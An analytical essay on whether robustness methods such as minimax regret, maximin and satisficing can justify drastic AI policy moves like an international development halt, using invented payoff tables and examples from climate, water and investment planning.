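# Can robustness analysis recommend drastic, irreversible action on AI?

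## The charge against robust planning and how such planning works

Robustness analysis is a family of methods for choosing actions when nobody can forecast the results with much confidence. Analysts write down many possible futures, or scenarios, and look for a robust action, one that does acceptably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of them. The more familiar procedure is to predict one future and pick the action that does best in it. Engineers do something like robustness analysis when they design a bridge to withstand many kinds of weather and earthquake, and armies and large companies have used versions of it for decades. Researchers in AI governance, the field that deals with the laws, agreements and institutions that steer AI, have taken it up more recently.

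The charge against robust planning is that it is overly cautious by design. A robust action must do tolerably in every scenario, and a drastic action (one that is costly, changes much at once and is hard to undo) nearly always does badly in at least one. An example is an enforced international halt to AI development beyond a set level. If advanced AI is very hard to control, a halt might prevent a catastrophe. If it is easy to control, the world would lose new medicines and a good deal of wealth for no benefit. The planner therefore rejects the halt because it fails in the second scenario, and rejects every other drastic proposal for its own reason. Only small actions remain, such as funding safety research or requiring companies to report accidents. In the scenario where AI is most dangerous, all these small actions together may be far too weak, and the planner has already ruled out everything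 that was strong enough.

This argument combines a logical claim and an empirical one. The logical claim is that the method cannot recommend a drastic move, whatever the facts. One sound case in which it does would refute this claim. The empirical claim is that analysts who look for robust actions end up recommending small ones. This could be true even if the logical claim is false, and the only way to check it is to look at the exercises people have run.

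### Deep uncertainty, and why AI is a case of it

Decision theorists have long separated risk, where each outcome has a known probability (as in roulette), from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or may not even mean anything. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, a philosophers' examination of robust planning, describe deep uncertainty as an attempt to map the many gradations at the bad end of that scale. The definition that matters most here comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow and gave it a meaning of their own. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of these:

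1. which model describes how actions lead to outcomes;
2. how likely the different values of the important unknowns are;
3. how good or bad the outcomes would be.

Disagreement alone can create deep uncertainty. If five governments each hold a confident view about AI but those views conflict, the group still faces deep uncertainty.

AI fits the definition rather well. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on extinction-level risks from AI, argues this from the record of AI forecasting. In a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI experts gave very different answers to the same questions, and their answers shifted with the wording. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus, the predictions only narrowly beat chance. The Forecasting Research Institute then had subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) debate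 for months, with rewards for persuading each other, and the two groups still did not converge on the risk of extinction from AI. Some of this evidence is old now, and forecasters may well have improved on narrower questions. The deeper problem, which practice can't fix, is that forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened before, and humanity has never been through a transition to AI of this kind.

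People who expect much less from AI accept the same premise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that probabilities of AI risk have no proper grounding and often differ between forecasters by orders of magnitude. They conclude that policymakers should prize robustness. Because two camps that disagree about much else both favor robust planning, it matters a good deal whether the method pushes everyone who uses it towards small steps.

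### How robust decision making works

Lempert and his co-authors set out a method called robust decision making. Analysts propose some actions, and a computer runs each one through a very large set of scenarios to find those where it fails. The analysts revise the actions in light of the failures and run them again. When they can no longer improve the actions without giving up much, they set out what each surviving action sacrifices, and the people responsible choose among them.

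To say that an action "fails" in a scenario they need a score, and Lempert and colleagues use regret: the gap between the result of the action taken and the best result that any available action would have given in that same scenario. For an action *j* in a future *f*,

Regret(*j*, *f*) = best performance of any action in *f* − performance of *j* in *f*.

An action's regret is how far its result falls short of the best available result. Planners sometimes divide regret by that best result, since missing it by $100 matters more when the best was $200 than when it was $1 million. A robust action has small regret across many futures and across the different values by which people might judge those futures.

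In their worked example, they consider what the world should do in the near term about growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. They meant it as a demonstration, not policy advice, but it tests the charge almost directly. The actions were ways to speed up "decoupling", the yearly rate at which pollution per unit of economic output falls. Sixteen fixed strategies covered every combination of adding 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points to that rate in the rich North and in the poor South. They scored the results on four measures of human welfare, two for the North alone and two for the whole world, with one measure in each pair giving weight to the environment.

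One of the sixteen strategies, Slight Speed-Up, added a single point in each region. Judged by the North's welfare without the environment, its regret was mild or nil across almost all of the 121 futures on the first chart. Judged by the world's welfare with the environment included, it had overwhelming regret wherever the economy grew too fast for decoupling to offset the added pollution, and it was barely better than doing nothing. Crash Effort, which added two points in the North and four in the South, did well in exactly those futures but badly in the ones where the pollution problem would mostly have solved itself. Each of the sixteen strategies failed overwhelmingly on at least one measure over a wide range of futures.

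The charge is half right about this case. The drastic strategy failed the test for the reason critics give, but the small one failed it too. Ruling out drastic moves because they do badly in some scenarios leaves small steps as the answer only if small steps don't do badly in any. When strategies are scored by regret, being too weak counts as doing badly.

The analysts then stopped fixing the amount of effort in advance and tried a strategy called No Increase, which sets a ceiling on emissions intensity from 2010 and has governments do whatever it takes each year to stay under it. This costs nothing in an easy future but can require a great deal in a hard one, so the plan still includes drastic effort, which governments make only if they need to. The analysts then ran a computer search from 500 random starting points for futures in which the strategy does badly. They found one in which cutting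 emissions in the South costs about ten times what past experience would suggest, and the strict ceiling wrecks the Southern economy.

A third version, Safety Valve, has the same goal, but governments relax the target if the yearly cost passes 1 percent of GDP. It did better than No Increase in the futures with high growth and slow decoupling. In its own worst case, clean-up is expensive, so governments stop at the cost limit, pollution keeps growing, and waves of epidemics devastate the South. The best strategy available in that future had looser targets that nobody was allowed to relax. Lempert and colleagues call the scenario perverse because it assumes future Southern leaders who care nothing for human health, and they expect that participants in a real exercise might reject it. They may be right, but a critic of robust planning will still notice that the most promising strategy in the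 study relaxes its target when action gets expensive, and that it fails in this scenario because it does so. Lempert and colleagues themselves warn that decision makers can feign adaptivity to put off hard choices.

Mogensen and Thorstad also quote Lempert and colleagues as writing, in 2006, that robust decision making "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complex problem to a few trade-offs. They add that they can find no rule in this literature for how small a "small regret" has to be. People choose that threshold, along with the list of actions and the set of scenarios. If the threshold is very strict, no action passes, not even a small step, while a looser one may admit a crash programme. There are stricter rules, such as minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, but robust decision making does not require them. The claim that the method cannot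 in principle recommend drastic moves is therefore hard to sustain, but the method alone cannot justify such a move either.

### Why small steps tend to win in practice

The claim about practice looks stronger, and the same RAND study shows one mechanism behind it. The team tested its strategies on three well-known scenarios from the sustainability debate: present trends continue, society slides into "Barbarization", or people's values change for the better. Slight Speed-Up was robust across these three, and even turned Barbarization into something close to the present-trends future. A planner who stopped there would have recommended this small step in good faith, without discovering that small changes in the assumptions behind Barbarization were enough to make the strategy fail catastrophically.

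Companies seem to have the same trouble. Mankins and Gottfredson (2022) write in *Strategy-Making in Turbulent Times* that the usual corporate exercise, with a best case, a worst case and a base case weighted by probability, "too often produces incremental thinking". They recommend extreme but plausible scenarios instead. Their main example is CMS Energy, a Michigan utility whose leaders drew up four futures, none of which they thought likely, and found that the company's habit of adding generating capacity bit by bit was risky in all four. The example shows that an incremental policy can fail a robustness test, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because it is a success story picked after the fact by people with an approach to promote.

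Another mechanism is the choice of what to compare policies with. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that stay helpful, "or at least not harmful", if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This standard compares each policy with doing nothing. A regret standard compares it with the best possible choice in each scenario, so a policy that is harmless in every scenario can still fall disastrously short in one of them. Early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" policies, easily meet the first standard, while licences for powerful models or a ban on releasing them openly can meet it only with difficulty. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also argues against such restrictions on other grounds: that governments could not enforce them as training gets cheaper, and that relying on them leaves society brittle if a model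 leaks. Those arguments might be right, but the definition of robustness puts restrictions at a disadvantage even without them.

### End states and going "all in"

The AI work that comes closest to addressing the charge directly borrows the idea of a "theory of victory" from warfare. Convergence Analysis uses the term to mean a desired end state combined with a strategy for reaching it. The end state must reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) to a negligible level and keep it there for a very long time, without locking humanity into a bad or mediocre future. The strategy must be plausible and guide action, so hoping for a lucky technical barrier does not count. The group discusses three candidates: an indefinite international moratorium on AI beyond some threshold; an "AI Leviathan", which is a single well-controlled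 AI system or AI-equipped agency with the power to enforce safety on everyone else; and defensive acceleration, in which governments push the protective uses of AI ahead of the dangerous ones.

Convergence Analysis asks that a theory of victory hold up across all plausible scenarios, which sounds like the demand that critics complain about. It then says that a robust theory will probably be a set of conditionals that prescribe different end states and strategies for different scenarios. A moratorium can be part of such a plan, just as a very costly clean-up was part of No Increase.

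When decisions must be made before anyone knows which scenario is real, the group would favour interventions that serve several theories of victory, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and building up AI governance organisations. If few or no such interventions exist, it might prefer to "go all in" on one theory or a small set of compatible theories.

This is an explicit way out of the small-steps trap, but the trigger looks wrong. Interventions that serve several end states will nearly always exist, since somebody can always raise awareness. The trigger should instead depend on whether these interventions are together strong enough to reach any of the end states. If they aren't, the case for committing to one end state is the same as if there were none. Committing also brings back the probabilities that planners had hoped to do without. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies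 will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then judge which group of scenarios is more likely.

### Decisive, drastic and irreversible moves

A decisive move, in these terms, is an action that by itself goes a long way towards one end state, usually at the expense of others. Convergence Analysis gives the early example of Bertrand Russell, who proposed shortly after Hiroshima that the United States use its temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons to impose disarmament on every country outside a close alliance with it, by war if necessary. Einstein rejected this kind of preventive war because he thought even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. The option was also available only until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

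Russell's plan was drastic as well as decisive, and parts of it were irreversible. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. Being hard to undo is part of what makes a move drastic, but a move is irreversible only when nothing anyone does later can restore the choices that existed before it. This has little to do with cost. Publishing an AI model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) costs almost nothing, but no one can recall them once copies have spread. A moratorium would be enormously costly, but Convergence Analysis counts it in the moratorium's favour that humanity could lift it once good safeguards exist. The AI Leviathan might be both drastic and permanent, since a mistake in its construction could be impossible to correct. Anthony Aguirre, whose case for a moratorium Convergence Analysis quotes, thinks there is very unlikely to be a way back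 from building superhuman general-purpose AI. If he is right, carrying on as usual leads to an irreversible act, while a drastic step like a moratorium would keep choices open.

Critics of drastic action tend to focus on features other than permanence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. A halt that legislatures debated and ratified would not meet the last criterion. One of their examples suggests that harsh restrictions can be temporary. The United States once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but courts and later administrations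 eventually rolled the restrictions back. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that each new technology with dangerous uses would bring more demands for control, and that the state's powers over what people may build and publish would keep growing. A government could lift a halt but keep the licensing office it had set up to enforce it.

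## What the main decision rules say about a costly move

Robustness analysis produces a table showing how each action turns out in each scenario, and the planner then needs a rule for choosing an action from it. The available rules treat costly moves very differently, so whether the analysis can recommend something like a halt depends a good deal on which rule the planner uses.

### Four rules

Write w(*a*, *s*) for the result of action *a* in scenario *s*, where a higher number is better. Dominance is the least controversial of the rules. Action *a* dominates action *b* if

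w(*a*, *s*) ≥ w(*b*, *s*) in every scenario *s*, and w(*a*, *s*) > w(*b*, *s*) in at least one.

Almost everyone agrees that a planner should never pick a dominated action. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that doing so on purpose would be "well, unintelligent". But ruling out dominated actions seldom leaves only one. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

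A costly move almost never dominates a less costly one. In a scenario where AI is harmless, a halt sacrifices something and prevents no harm, so including one such scenario is enough to stop the halt from dominating, unless its side benefits make up for the loss. If "robust" meant "dominant", the critics would be right that drastic moves are never robust. But the less costly action usually doesn't dominate the halt either, because it does worse where the danger is real. Dominance therefore doesn't settle the question, and a robust case for a costly move needs another rule.

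The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, which looks only at the worst result of each action:

choose the *a* with the highest value of min over *s* of w(*a*, *s*).

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and thought this too pessimistic. He suggested what people now call minimax regret, which looks only at the largest regret of each action:

choose the *a* with the lowest value of max over *s* of Regret(*a*, *s*).

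Satisficing needs a threshold *t* for what counts as acceptable:

choose the *a* for which w(*a*, *s*) ≥ *t* in the largest number of scenarios.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about a costly move. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026) considers a company's headquarters that must decide how much its managers may invest, without knowing how productive their projects are. Since a project might produce nothing, spending nothing has the best worst case, so under maximin headquarters would never invest, however good the projects might turn out to be. Minimax regret also counts the profit lost by refusing a good project, so it can justify spending. Che and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Against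 Nature*, chose minimax regret for a similar reason. They study someone who learns from data of unknown quality, and under maximin that person would ignore the data because in the worst case they are worthless.

The critics seem to have maximin in mind, since there is always some scenario in which a halt achieves nothing. Maximin, though, rules out drastic action only when inaction has a tolerable worst case. This condition holds in the investment example, where a company that invests nothing is safe, but it may not hold for AI, since doing nothing might lead to the worst result of all.

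### An invented example

The table below uses made-up numbers on a scale from 0, a catastrophe, to 100, about as good as things could be. It covers three scenarios: AI is benign, AI is dangerous and countries would keep an agreement to halt, or AI is dangerous and such an agreement would fail. The table assumes that the danger is slightly milder in the third scenario, so carrying on scores 20 there rather than 0. None of the results below depends on that assumption.

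"Cheap preparation" means measures such as safety research and accident reporting. "Build capacity to halt" means creating the technical, legal and institutional means for a halt without yet deciding to use them. There are proposals for building this capacity.

| Action | AI benign | AI dangerous | AI dangerous and the agreement fails | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 90 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
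| Cheap preparation | 92 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 70 |
| Build capacity to halt | 85 | 60 | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| Halt now | 60 | 80 | 15 | 15 | 32 |

The best numbers in the table are 92 if AI is benign, 80 if AI is dangerous, and 35 if the agreement fails. Halting now falls short of these by 32, 0 and 20, so its largest regret is 32. Capacity falls short by 7, 20 and 0, so its largest regret is 20.

Dominance eliminates only carrying on, which is worse than cheap preparation in every scenario. Capacity ranks first under both maximin and minimax regret. Under satisficing, the answer depends on the threshold. At 30, capacity is the only action that passes in all three scenarios. At 50, capacity and halting tie for the most, passing in two each. At 88, only carrying on and cheap preparation pass, and only if AI is benign. A planner who insists on an excellent result will therefore choose small steps here,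 roughly as the critics predict.

Building capacity loses 7 points in the benign scenario, so it isn't a trivial step, but a critic could fairly call it a compromise. If nobody can build that capacity and its row is removed, halting now wins under both rules, even though it doesn't dominate any other option in the table. Its maximum regret is 32, against 70 for preparation, and its worst-case score, which maximin compares, is 15 against 10.

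An invented case is enough to refute the logical claim that robustness analysis can never recommend a drastic move, but it doesn't show that real payoffs resemble the invented ones.

Minimax regret can favor the harsher option with real data too. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski returns to a study of juvenile offenders in Utah that he had done with Daniel Nagin. Judges had confined 11 percent of the offenders, and 23 percent of those did not offend again within two years. Of the other 89 percent, 41 percent did not offend again. Manski compares confining everybody with confining nobody. Without assumptions about how each group would have done under the other sentence, the success rate is between 36 and 47 percent if nobody is confined and between about 3 and 92 percent if everybody is. The largest regret is 0.55 for confining nobody and 0.45 for confining everybody, so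 minimax regret favors mandatory confinement.

That result should make people slightly wary of using the rule to argue for drastic action. Confinement wins largely because judges had rarely tried it, so nobody can rule out that it works very well. The calculation also ignores every effect of confinement on the young people except reoffending. Nobody has tried a global halt on AI, and a planner who puts few constraints on the scenarios could make one look attractive in the same way.

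### Where the verdict tips

The payoffs in such a table are guesses, so it's useful to ask how far they would have to move before the recommendation changes.

In the table without the capacity row, the most doubtful number is probably the 15 for a halt whose agreement fails, because a failed halt might leave the cautious countries behind or even lead to war. If we replace that number with *x*, the regret from halting in that scenario is 25 − *x*, since the best alternative is preparation, which scores 25. This exceeds preparation's largest regret of 70 only when *x* is below −45. A failed halt would therefore have to be far worse than the catastrophe that scored 0, for example because it set off a nuclear war that the world would otherwise have avoided.

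Maximin stops recommending the halt much sooner, once *x* falls below 10. A drastic precaution has its own worst case, and when that is worse than the result of a modest step, maximin recommends the modest step. Worst-case thinking therefore doesn't always favor drastic precaution, although people often associate the two.

With the capacity row back in, the main concern is that capacity's score of 60 when AI is dangerous may be too high, because governments might build the means to halt and then hesitate too long to use them. If the score falls below 48, capacity's regret there rises above 32, and minimax regret favors halting now because building capacity would waste too much of what a halt could achieve. Maximin still favors building capacity until the score falls to 15, because its worst result is better than that of a failed halt. The two rules therefore disagree when the score is between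 15 and 48.

Anyone arguing for an immediate halt on grounds of regret should focus on this number, because whether governments would use their capacity in time matters more here than how dangerous AI might be.

### Options that nobody chooses

Regret compares each action with the best one available, so the ranking depends on which other actions are available. If a failed halt scores −40 and capacity is not an option, the largest regret is 65 for halting and 70 for preparation, so halting ranks first. Adding capacity raises the best result when the agreement fails from 25 to 35. This raises the regret from halting in that case to 75, while the largest regret for preparation stays at 70, so preparation now ranks above halting.

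Capacity ranks first, but the order of the other two options matters if a parliament then rejects the capacity plan. A planner who goes down the old list will choose preparation, while one who redoes the calculation will choose the halt, even though neither action has changed.

An option can even change the winner without being chosen. Suppose the original table also included a proposal to dismantle all the world's large data centers at once, with scores of 0, 95 and 0. Its largest regret is 92, so the rule would never select it. But it raises the best score if AI is dangerous from 80 to 95, which raises capacity's regret in that case from 20 to 35. Halting now still has a largest regret of 32, so it wins. An advocate of a halt could therefore make halting win by adding a more extreme option.

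Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that adding a suitable new option can make minimax regret select any action that is best in some scenario. They worry mainly about infrastructure planning, where firms that submit projects could exploit this. International negotiations over AI seem at least as vulnerable, since the parties themselves propose the options.

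Decision theorists call the condition that fails here the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimizes regret is indifferent between three moves. When one of them becomes unavailable, the player strictly prefers one of the other two. This can't happen if people compare options by their worst expected result, because that result doesn't depend on which other options are available. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret, arguing that an unchosen option should not alter the choice. Manski does not think this is a sound reason to dismiss the rule.

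Both views have some merit. If capacity to halt is a real possibility, ignoring it is a missed opportunity, and it seems reasonable for its presence to change how one judges other actions. The data center proposal is different because nobody would carry it out. Under minimax regret, adding an option that is never strictly the best in any scenario cannot change the choice among the existing ones. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this weaker condition in its own version of the rule. Planners can therefore check which action sets the best result in each scenario and whether anybody could and would take it.

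### One scenario can settle the verdict

Maximin evaluates an action by its worst payoff and minimax regret by its largest regret, so a single scenario may determine the result under either rule. The two rules are sensitive to different scenarios.

Suppose we add to the original table a hopeless scenario in which AI destroys nearly everything whatever anyone does. Carrying on and cheap preparation score 2 there, since people at least get a few good years, while capacity scores 1 and halting 0. Maximin now recommends cheap preparation because of a one-point difference in a world where policy hardly matters. Minimax regret still favors capacity because the regrets in the hopeless scenario are tiny. Anderson and Zachary consider this one of the main attractions of regret for planners, because it lets them concentrate on scenarios in which their decision makes a real difference.

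But extremely good scenarios can change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose instead that the added scenario is one where AI is safe and brings extraordinary abundance, with scores of 300 for carrying on, 302 for preparation, 225 for capacity and 100 for a halt. Capacity's largest regret becomes 77, and preparation wins because its largest regret is only 70. Maximin's recommendation doesn't change, because it depends only on each action's worst result. So an optimist can make the costly options lose under minimax regret by adding one sufficiently good scenario, even a very unlikely one.

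Leaving out a scenario can matter just as much. If we remove capacity from the original table and leave out the scenario in which AI is dangerous and an agreement holds, preparation beats halting in both remaining scenarios and so dominates it. A planner who omits that scenario because it seems obvious that countries would never keep an agreement has therefore ruled out the halt before applying any decision rule.

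A long list of scenarios offers less protection than its length suggests. Anderson and Zachary show that if planners set *n* continuous quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax solution. If planners must choose the length of a halt and the computing power at which it applies, at most three scenarios determine the answer, even if the list has hundreds. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

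Dominitz and Manski make much the same point, that with everything else fixed, the chosen action "can vary markedly" with the set of possible states of the world. Their paper asks whether AI on its current path will handle missing data better than people do, which they doubt. Despite its title, it doesn't apply minimax regret to the decision whether to build or halt superintelligence. But it does describe two opposite mistakes in drawing up scenarios. One is "incredible certitude", or strong belief without a credible basis, which leads to too few scenarios and makes some actions wrongly appear dominated. The other is disregarding credible information, which leads to too many scenarios, so bad actions aren't ruled out.

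Their example from election polls shows how hard it is to find a middle course. In one American poll from May 2024, 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Nearly all the precision of the 54.4 percent figure comes from assuming that they resembled those who did. The same is probably true of most scenario lists for AI, where there is even less data, and the people who draw them up should at least say which assumption excludes which future.

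### How often the rules disagree in practice

Invented tables can make disagreement between rules look more common than it is. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) tested this on three water-management problems: the water supply of southern Adelaide (72 plans, 125 scenarios), the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 plans, 28 scenarios), and flood protection on the Waas, a hypothetical river modeled on part of the Rhine delta (11 plans, 3,000 scenarios).

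They explain the disagreements by breaking every measure of robustness into three steps. The analyst first decides whether to count the raw result, the regret, or only whether the result is acceptable. The analyst then chooses which scenarios to look at, which may be all of them or only the worst, and finally combines the numbers, for instance by averaging them or measuring how much they vary. Two measures tend to agree when they share these steps, especially the last. If one plan is better than another in every scenario, every measure ranks them the same way. Costly moves are almost never better or worse than the alternatives in every scenario, so we should expect the choice of measure to matter for them.

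For each pair of measures, McPhail and colleagues calculated the share of plan pairs that both measures ranked in the same order. The table below gives their figures for minimax regret against maximin and against a plain average over all scenarios.

| Problem and goal | Agreement with maximin | Agreement with plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, water supply | 46% | 95% |
| Lake Como, flood protection | 98% | 95% |
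| Lake Como, irrigation | 90% | 94% |
| Waas, flood damage | 98% | 100% |
| Waas, casualties | 89% | 89% |

The rules mostly agree, but Adelaide is a large exception. Many plans there had a reliability of 0 percent in their worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal even though they differed on other measures. AI policy may well be more like Adelaide than Lake Como, because if the list of futures includes some in which AI kills everyone under most policies, many very different policies will share the same worst result.

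In these cases at least, minimax regret ranks plans much as the plain average does, which amounts to treating all scenarios as equally likely, even though the rule supposedly does without probabilities. This is limited evidence, because earlier studies had already selected the plans for good performance, and water plans differ from one another much less than a global halt differs from business as usual.

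McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the problem. They recommend satisficing when there is a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water. Regret fits better when planners also fear spending heavily on something they turn out not to need. A halt on AI raises both concerns, so this advice doesn't single out one measure.

### Can "good enough" be justified?

Satisficing is the rule closest to how practitioners of robust decision making talk, but it isn't obvious why anyone should aim for an acceptable result, rather than the best one, in many scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad look for an answer in voting theory. They imagine each probability estimate that fits the evidence as a voter and each policy as a candidate.

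If every voter backs only the best policy, similar policies split the vote. Suppose that 60 percent of voters prefer a climate policy that mixes taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. The mixed policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of it with different subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly, the tax wins with 40 percent against 30 and 30. Under approval voting, where voters can approve of every policy they find acceptable, most will approve of both versions, and the split no longer changes the result. Satisficing works the same way. Planners can divide any policy into as many versions as they like, and a halt could easily appear on a list in five versions with different lengths and limits.

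The argument requires that a policy's acceptability not depend on which other policies are available, a condition that many users of robust decision making don't meet. Lempert and colleagues define an acceptable result by its regret, which depends on the alternatives. Suppose that a result in the invented table is acceptable if its regret is at most 10. When the agreement fails, halting has a regret of 10 without the capacity row, so it is acceptable. Adding the capacity row raises that regret to 20 and makes halting unacceptable, although its result is still 15. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold.

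They think this is especially right for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they knew that nobody could have prevented it and regret was therefore zero. This seems right about what "catastrophe" means, but less decisive as advice about what to do, because a disaster that no action can prevent gives no reason to choose one action over another. A fixed threshold also ignores how far an action falls short of it, so with a threshold of 30, a score of 29 counts the same as extinction.

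A deeper problem is that satisficing counts scenarios, which seems to give each one equal weight. In the invented table, with a threshold of 70, each of the four actions passes in exactly one scenario: halting when AI is dangerous and an agreement holds, and the other three when AI is benign. If we split the benign scenario into one with fast medical progress and one with slow, and keep the scores the same, halting drops to last place. If we instead split the scenario in which AI is dangerous and an agreement holds, halting comes first. Neither split changes the results of maximin or minimax regret.

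Mogensen and Thorstad take seriously the worry that the weights given to "voters" are probabilities in disguise, since practitioners turned to robustness to avoid probabilities. If the voters are probability estimates, one can reply that perhaps none of them is uniquely correct, in which case an estimate's weight isn't the probability that it is true. This reply fails if the voters are plain scenarios, because exactly one scenario will turn out to be real. Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to deny that the weights are probabilities in that case.

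The tools also have no record of success, because they are recent and the policies play out over decades or centuries. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the norm deserves more work and that some other voting method might turn out better than approval voting. This is rather weak support for using satisficing to decide on a halt. It seems safer to use it only to rule out actions with unacceptable results in too many scenarios, and to choose among the rest on other grounds.

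### The expected-value objection

Many economists and philosophers would say that all these difficulties come from refusing to use probabilities. The philosopher John Broome, writing on climate policy, admits that the evidence does not determine the probabilities but thinks one should still make a best guess and maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad quote his advice to "do your best with probabilities and values".

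A well-known theorem supports this view. Savage proved in 1954 that people whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions act as if they had probabilities and maximized expected utility. Anderson and Zachary summarize the literature as showing that any rule that doesn't imply probabilities will in some circumstances violate a condition that seems reasonable. The trouble with irrelevant alternatives is an example. It disappears under expected value, because the action with the lowest average regret always has the highest average result.

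The objection is strongest against a costly move justified only by minimax regret. Once a scenario is on the list, the rule ignores how likely it is. In the table without capacity, it recommends halting whether the chance of dangerous AI is one in two or one in a million. Setting aside the possibility of a failed agreement, halting has a higher expected value than preparation only when that chance exceeds about 31 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent will see no reason to give up 32 points in a world that is almost certainly benign.

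Mogensen and Thorstad describe the reply that they think drives interest in robustness, which is that a policy that is best on one's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probabilities that the evidence supports equally well. If forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude, the 2 percent is a fragile basis for doing little. Ignoring probabilities also need not make outcomes much worse. Anderson and Zachary simulated random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret gave an average cost of 0.329, and the rule that minimizes the worst cost gave 0.343. Using the probabilities to minimize the average cost directly would give 0.325. Ignoring probabilities may do far more harm in real decisions about AI, where the payoffs and probabilities may be very different.

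The reply is a good argument against false precision, but it doesn't justify ignoring likelihood altogether. Planners who list a scenario have already judged it plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgment of probability. It seems better to make that judgment openly. With the full invented table, for instance, preparation has the highest expected value if the total chance that AI is dangerous is below about 12 percent, however that chance is divided between an agreement that holds and one that fails. Above about 41 percent, preparation never has the highest expected value. Halting now has it only if the chance that AI is dangerous and an agreement also holds is more than half. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below one of these thresholds.

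Anderson and Zachary describe a way to build partial agreement of this sort into the rule. Planners state the range of probabilities they accept and choose the action that does best under the least favorable probabilities in that range. Suppose that capacity is not available and the planners agree only that the chance of dangerous AI with a working agreement is at most 45 percent. Preparation has regret only in that scenario, so its average regret can't exceed 45 percent of 70, or 31.5. The average regret of halting can still reach 32, if AI is certain to be benign. The recommendation therefore switches from halting to preparation, under a limit that even many worried people might accept. If capacity is available, the rule recommends it whatever limit they choose. Even with a limit of zero, its largest average regret is 7, against 10 for preparation.

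Either camp can therefore support a costly move. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses minimax regret to argue for faster cuts in emissions, and an expected-value theorist with a high estimate of the danger could support a halt on AI. The camps disagree when the case for a costly move depends on a scenario that one considers very unlikely and the other thinks can't be given a probability.

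## Cheap safe moves and costly robust ones in scenario exercises on AI

A decision rule can select a costly move only if someone has listed it as an option. Whether robust planners end up with small steps therefore depends partly on which options planners working on AI considered and which they kept. Checking this requires a way to sort their recommendations, and a scheme from business strategy is a good place to start.

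### Four kinds of move

In *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, a 1997 article for managers, Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie sort strategic moves into three kinds. No-regrets moves, like cutting costs or gathering intelligence on competitors, pay off whatever happens. Options are modest first investments, such as a pilot trial or a license for a new technology, that let a company scale up or pull back once it knows more. Big bets are major commitments that bring large payoffs in some scenarios and large losses in others. Kodak was making one at the time, spending $500 million a year on digital photography in the hope of changing how people take and store pictures.

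In this scheme every major commitment is a bet, so there is no category for a move that requires a large sacrifice in every scenario but leads to disaster in none. Suppose a town on a flood plain doesn't know whether the river will rise. Clearing the drains is a no-regret move, since it also helps in ordinary rain. Paying a farmer for the right to buy land on the hill later is an option. Building one high dam and more houses below it is a big bet. Moving the whole town uphill is the missing fourth kind of move. The residents pay for it even if the river never rises, but nobody drowns if it does. The gap probably matters less to a company, which can usually do nothing for a while without serious harm, than to anyone for whom carrying on might itself be the disaster.

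Telling the four apart requires a line below which a result counts as a disaster. Then:

- A no-regret move does better than carrying on in every scenario.
- An option costs little in every scenario, and most of its value disappears if nobody can take a larger step later.
- A big bet costs a lot, and in at least one scenario it ends in a disaster that another available action would have avoided.
- A robust drastic move costs a lot in every scenario, and its result stays above the disaster line in all of them.

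Robust drastic moves and big bets differ only in their worst result, so a proposal can shift from one category to the other when somebody adds a scenario or changes the minimum acceptable payoff. In the invented payoff table, for example, halting now is a robust drastic move if that minimum is 15 or lower and a big bet if it is 20.

A robust drastic move is almost never a no-regret move, just as a costly move almost never dominates, because one scenario without a flood is enough to rule out either. Considering only no-regret moves therefore excludes nearly all robust drastic ones.

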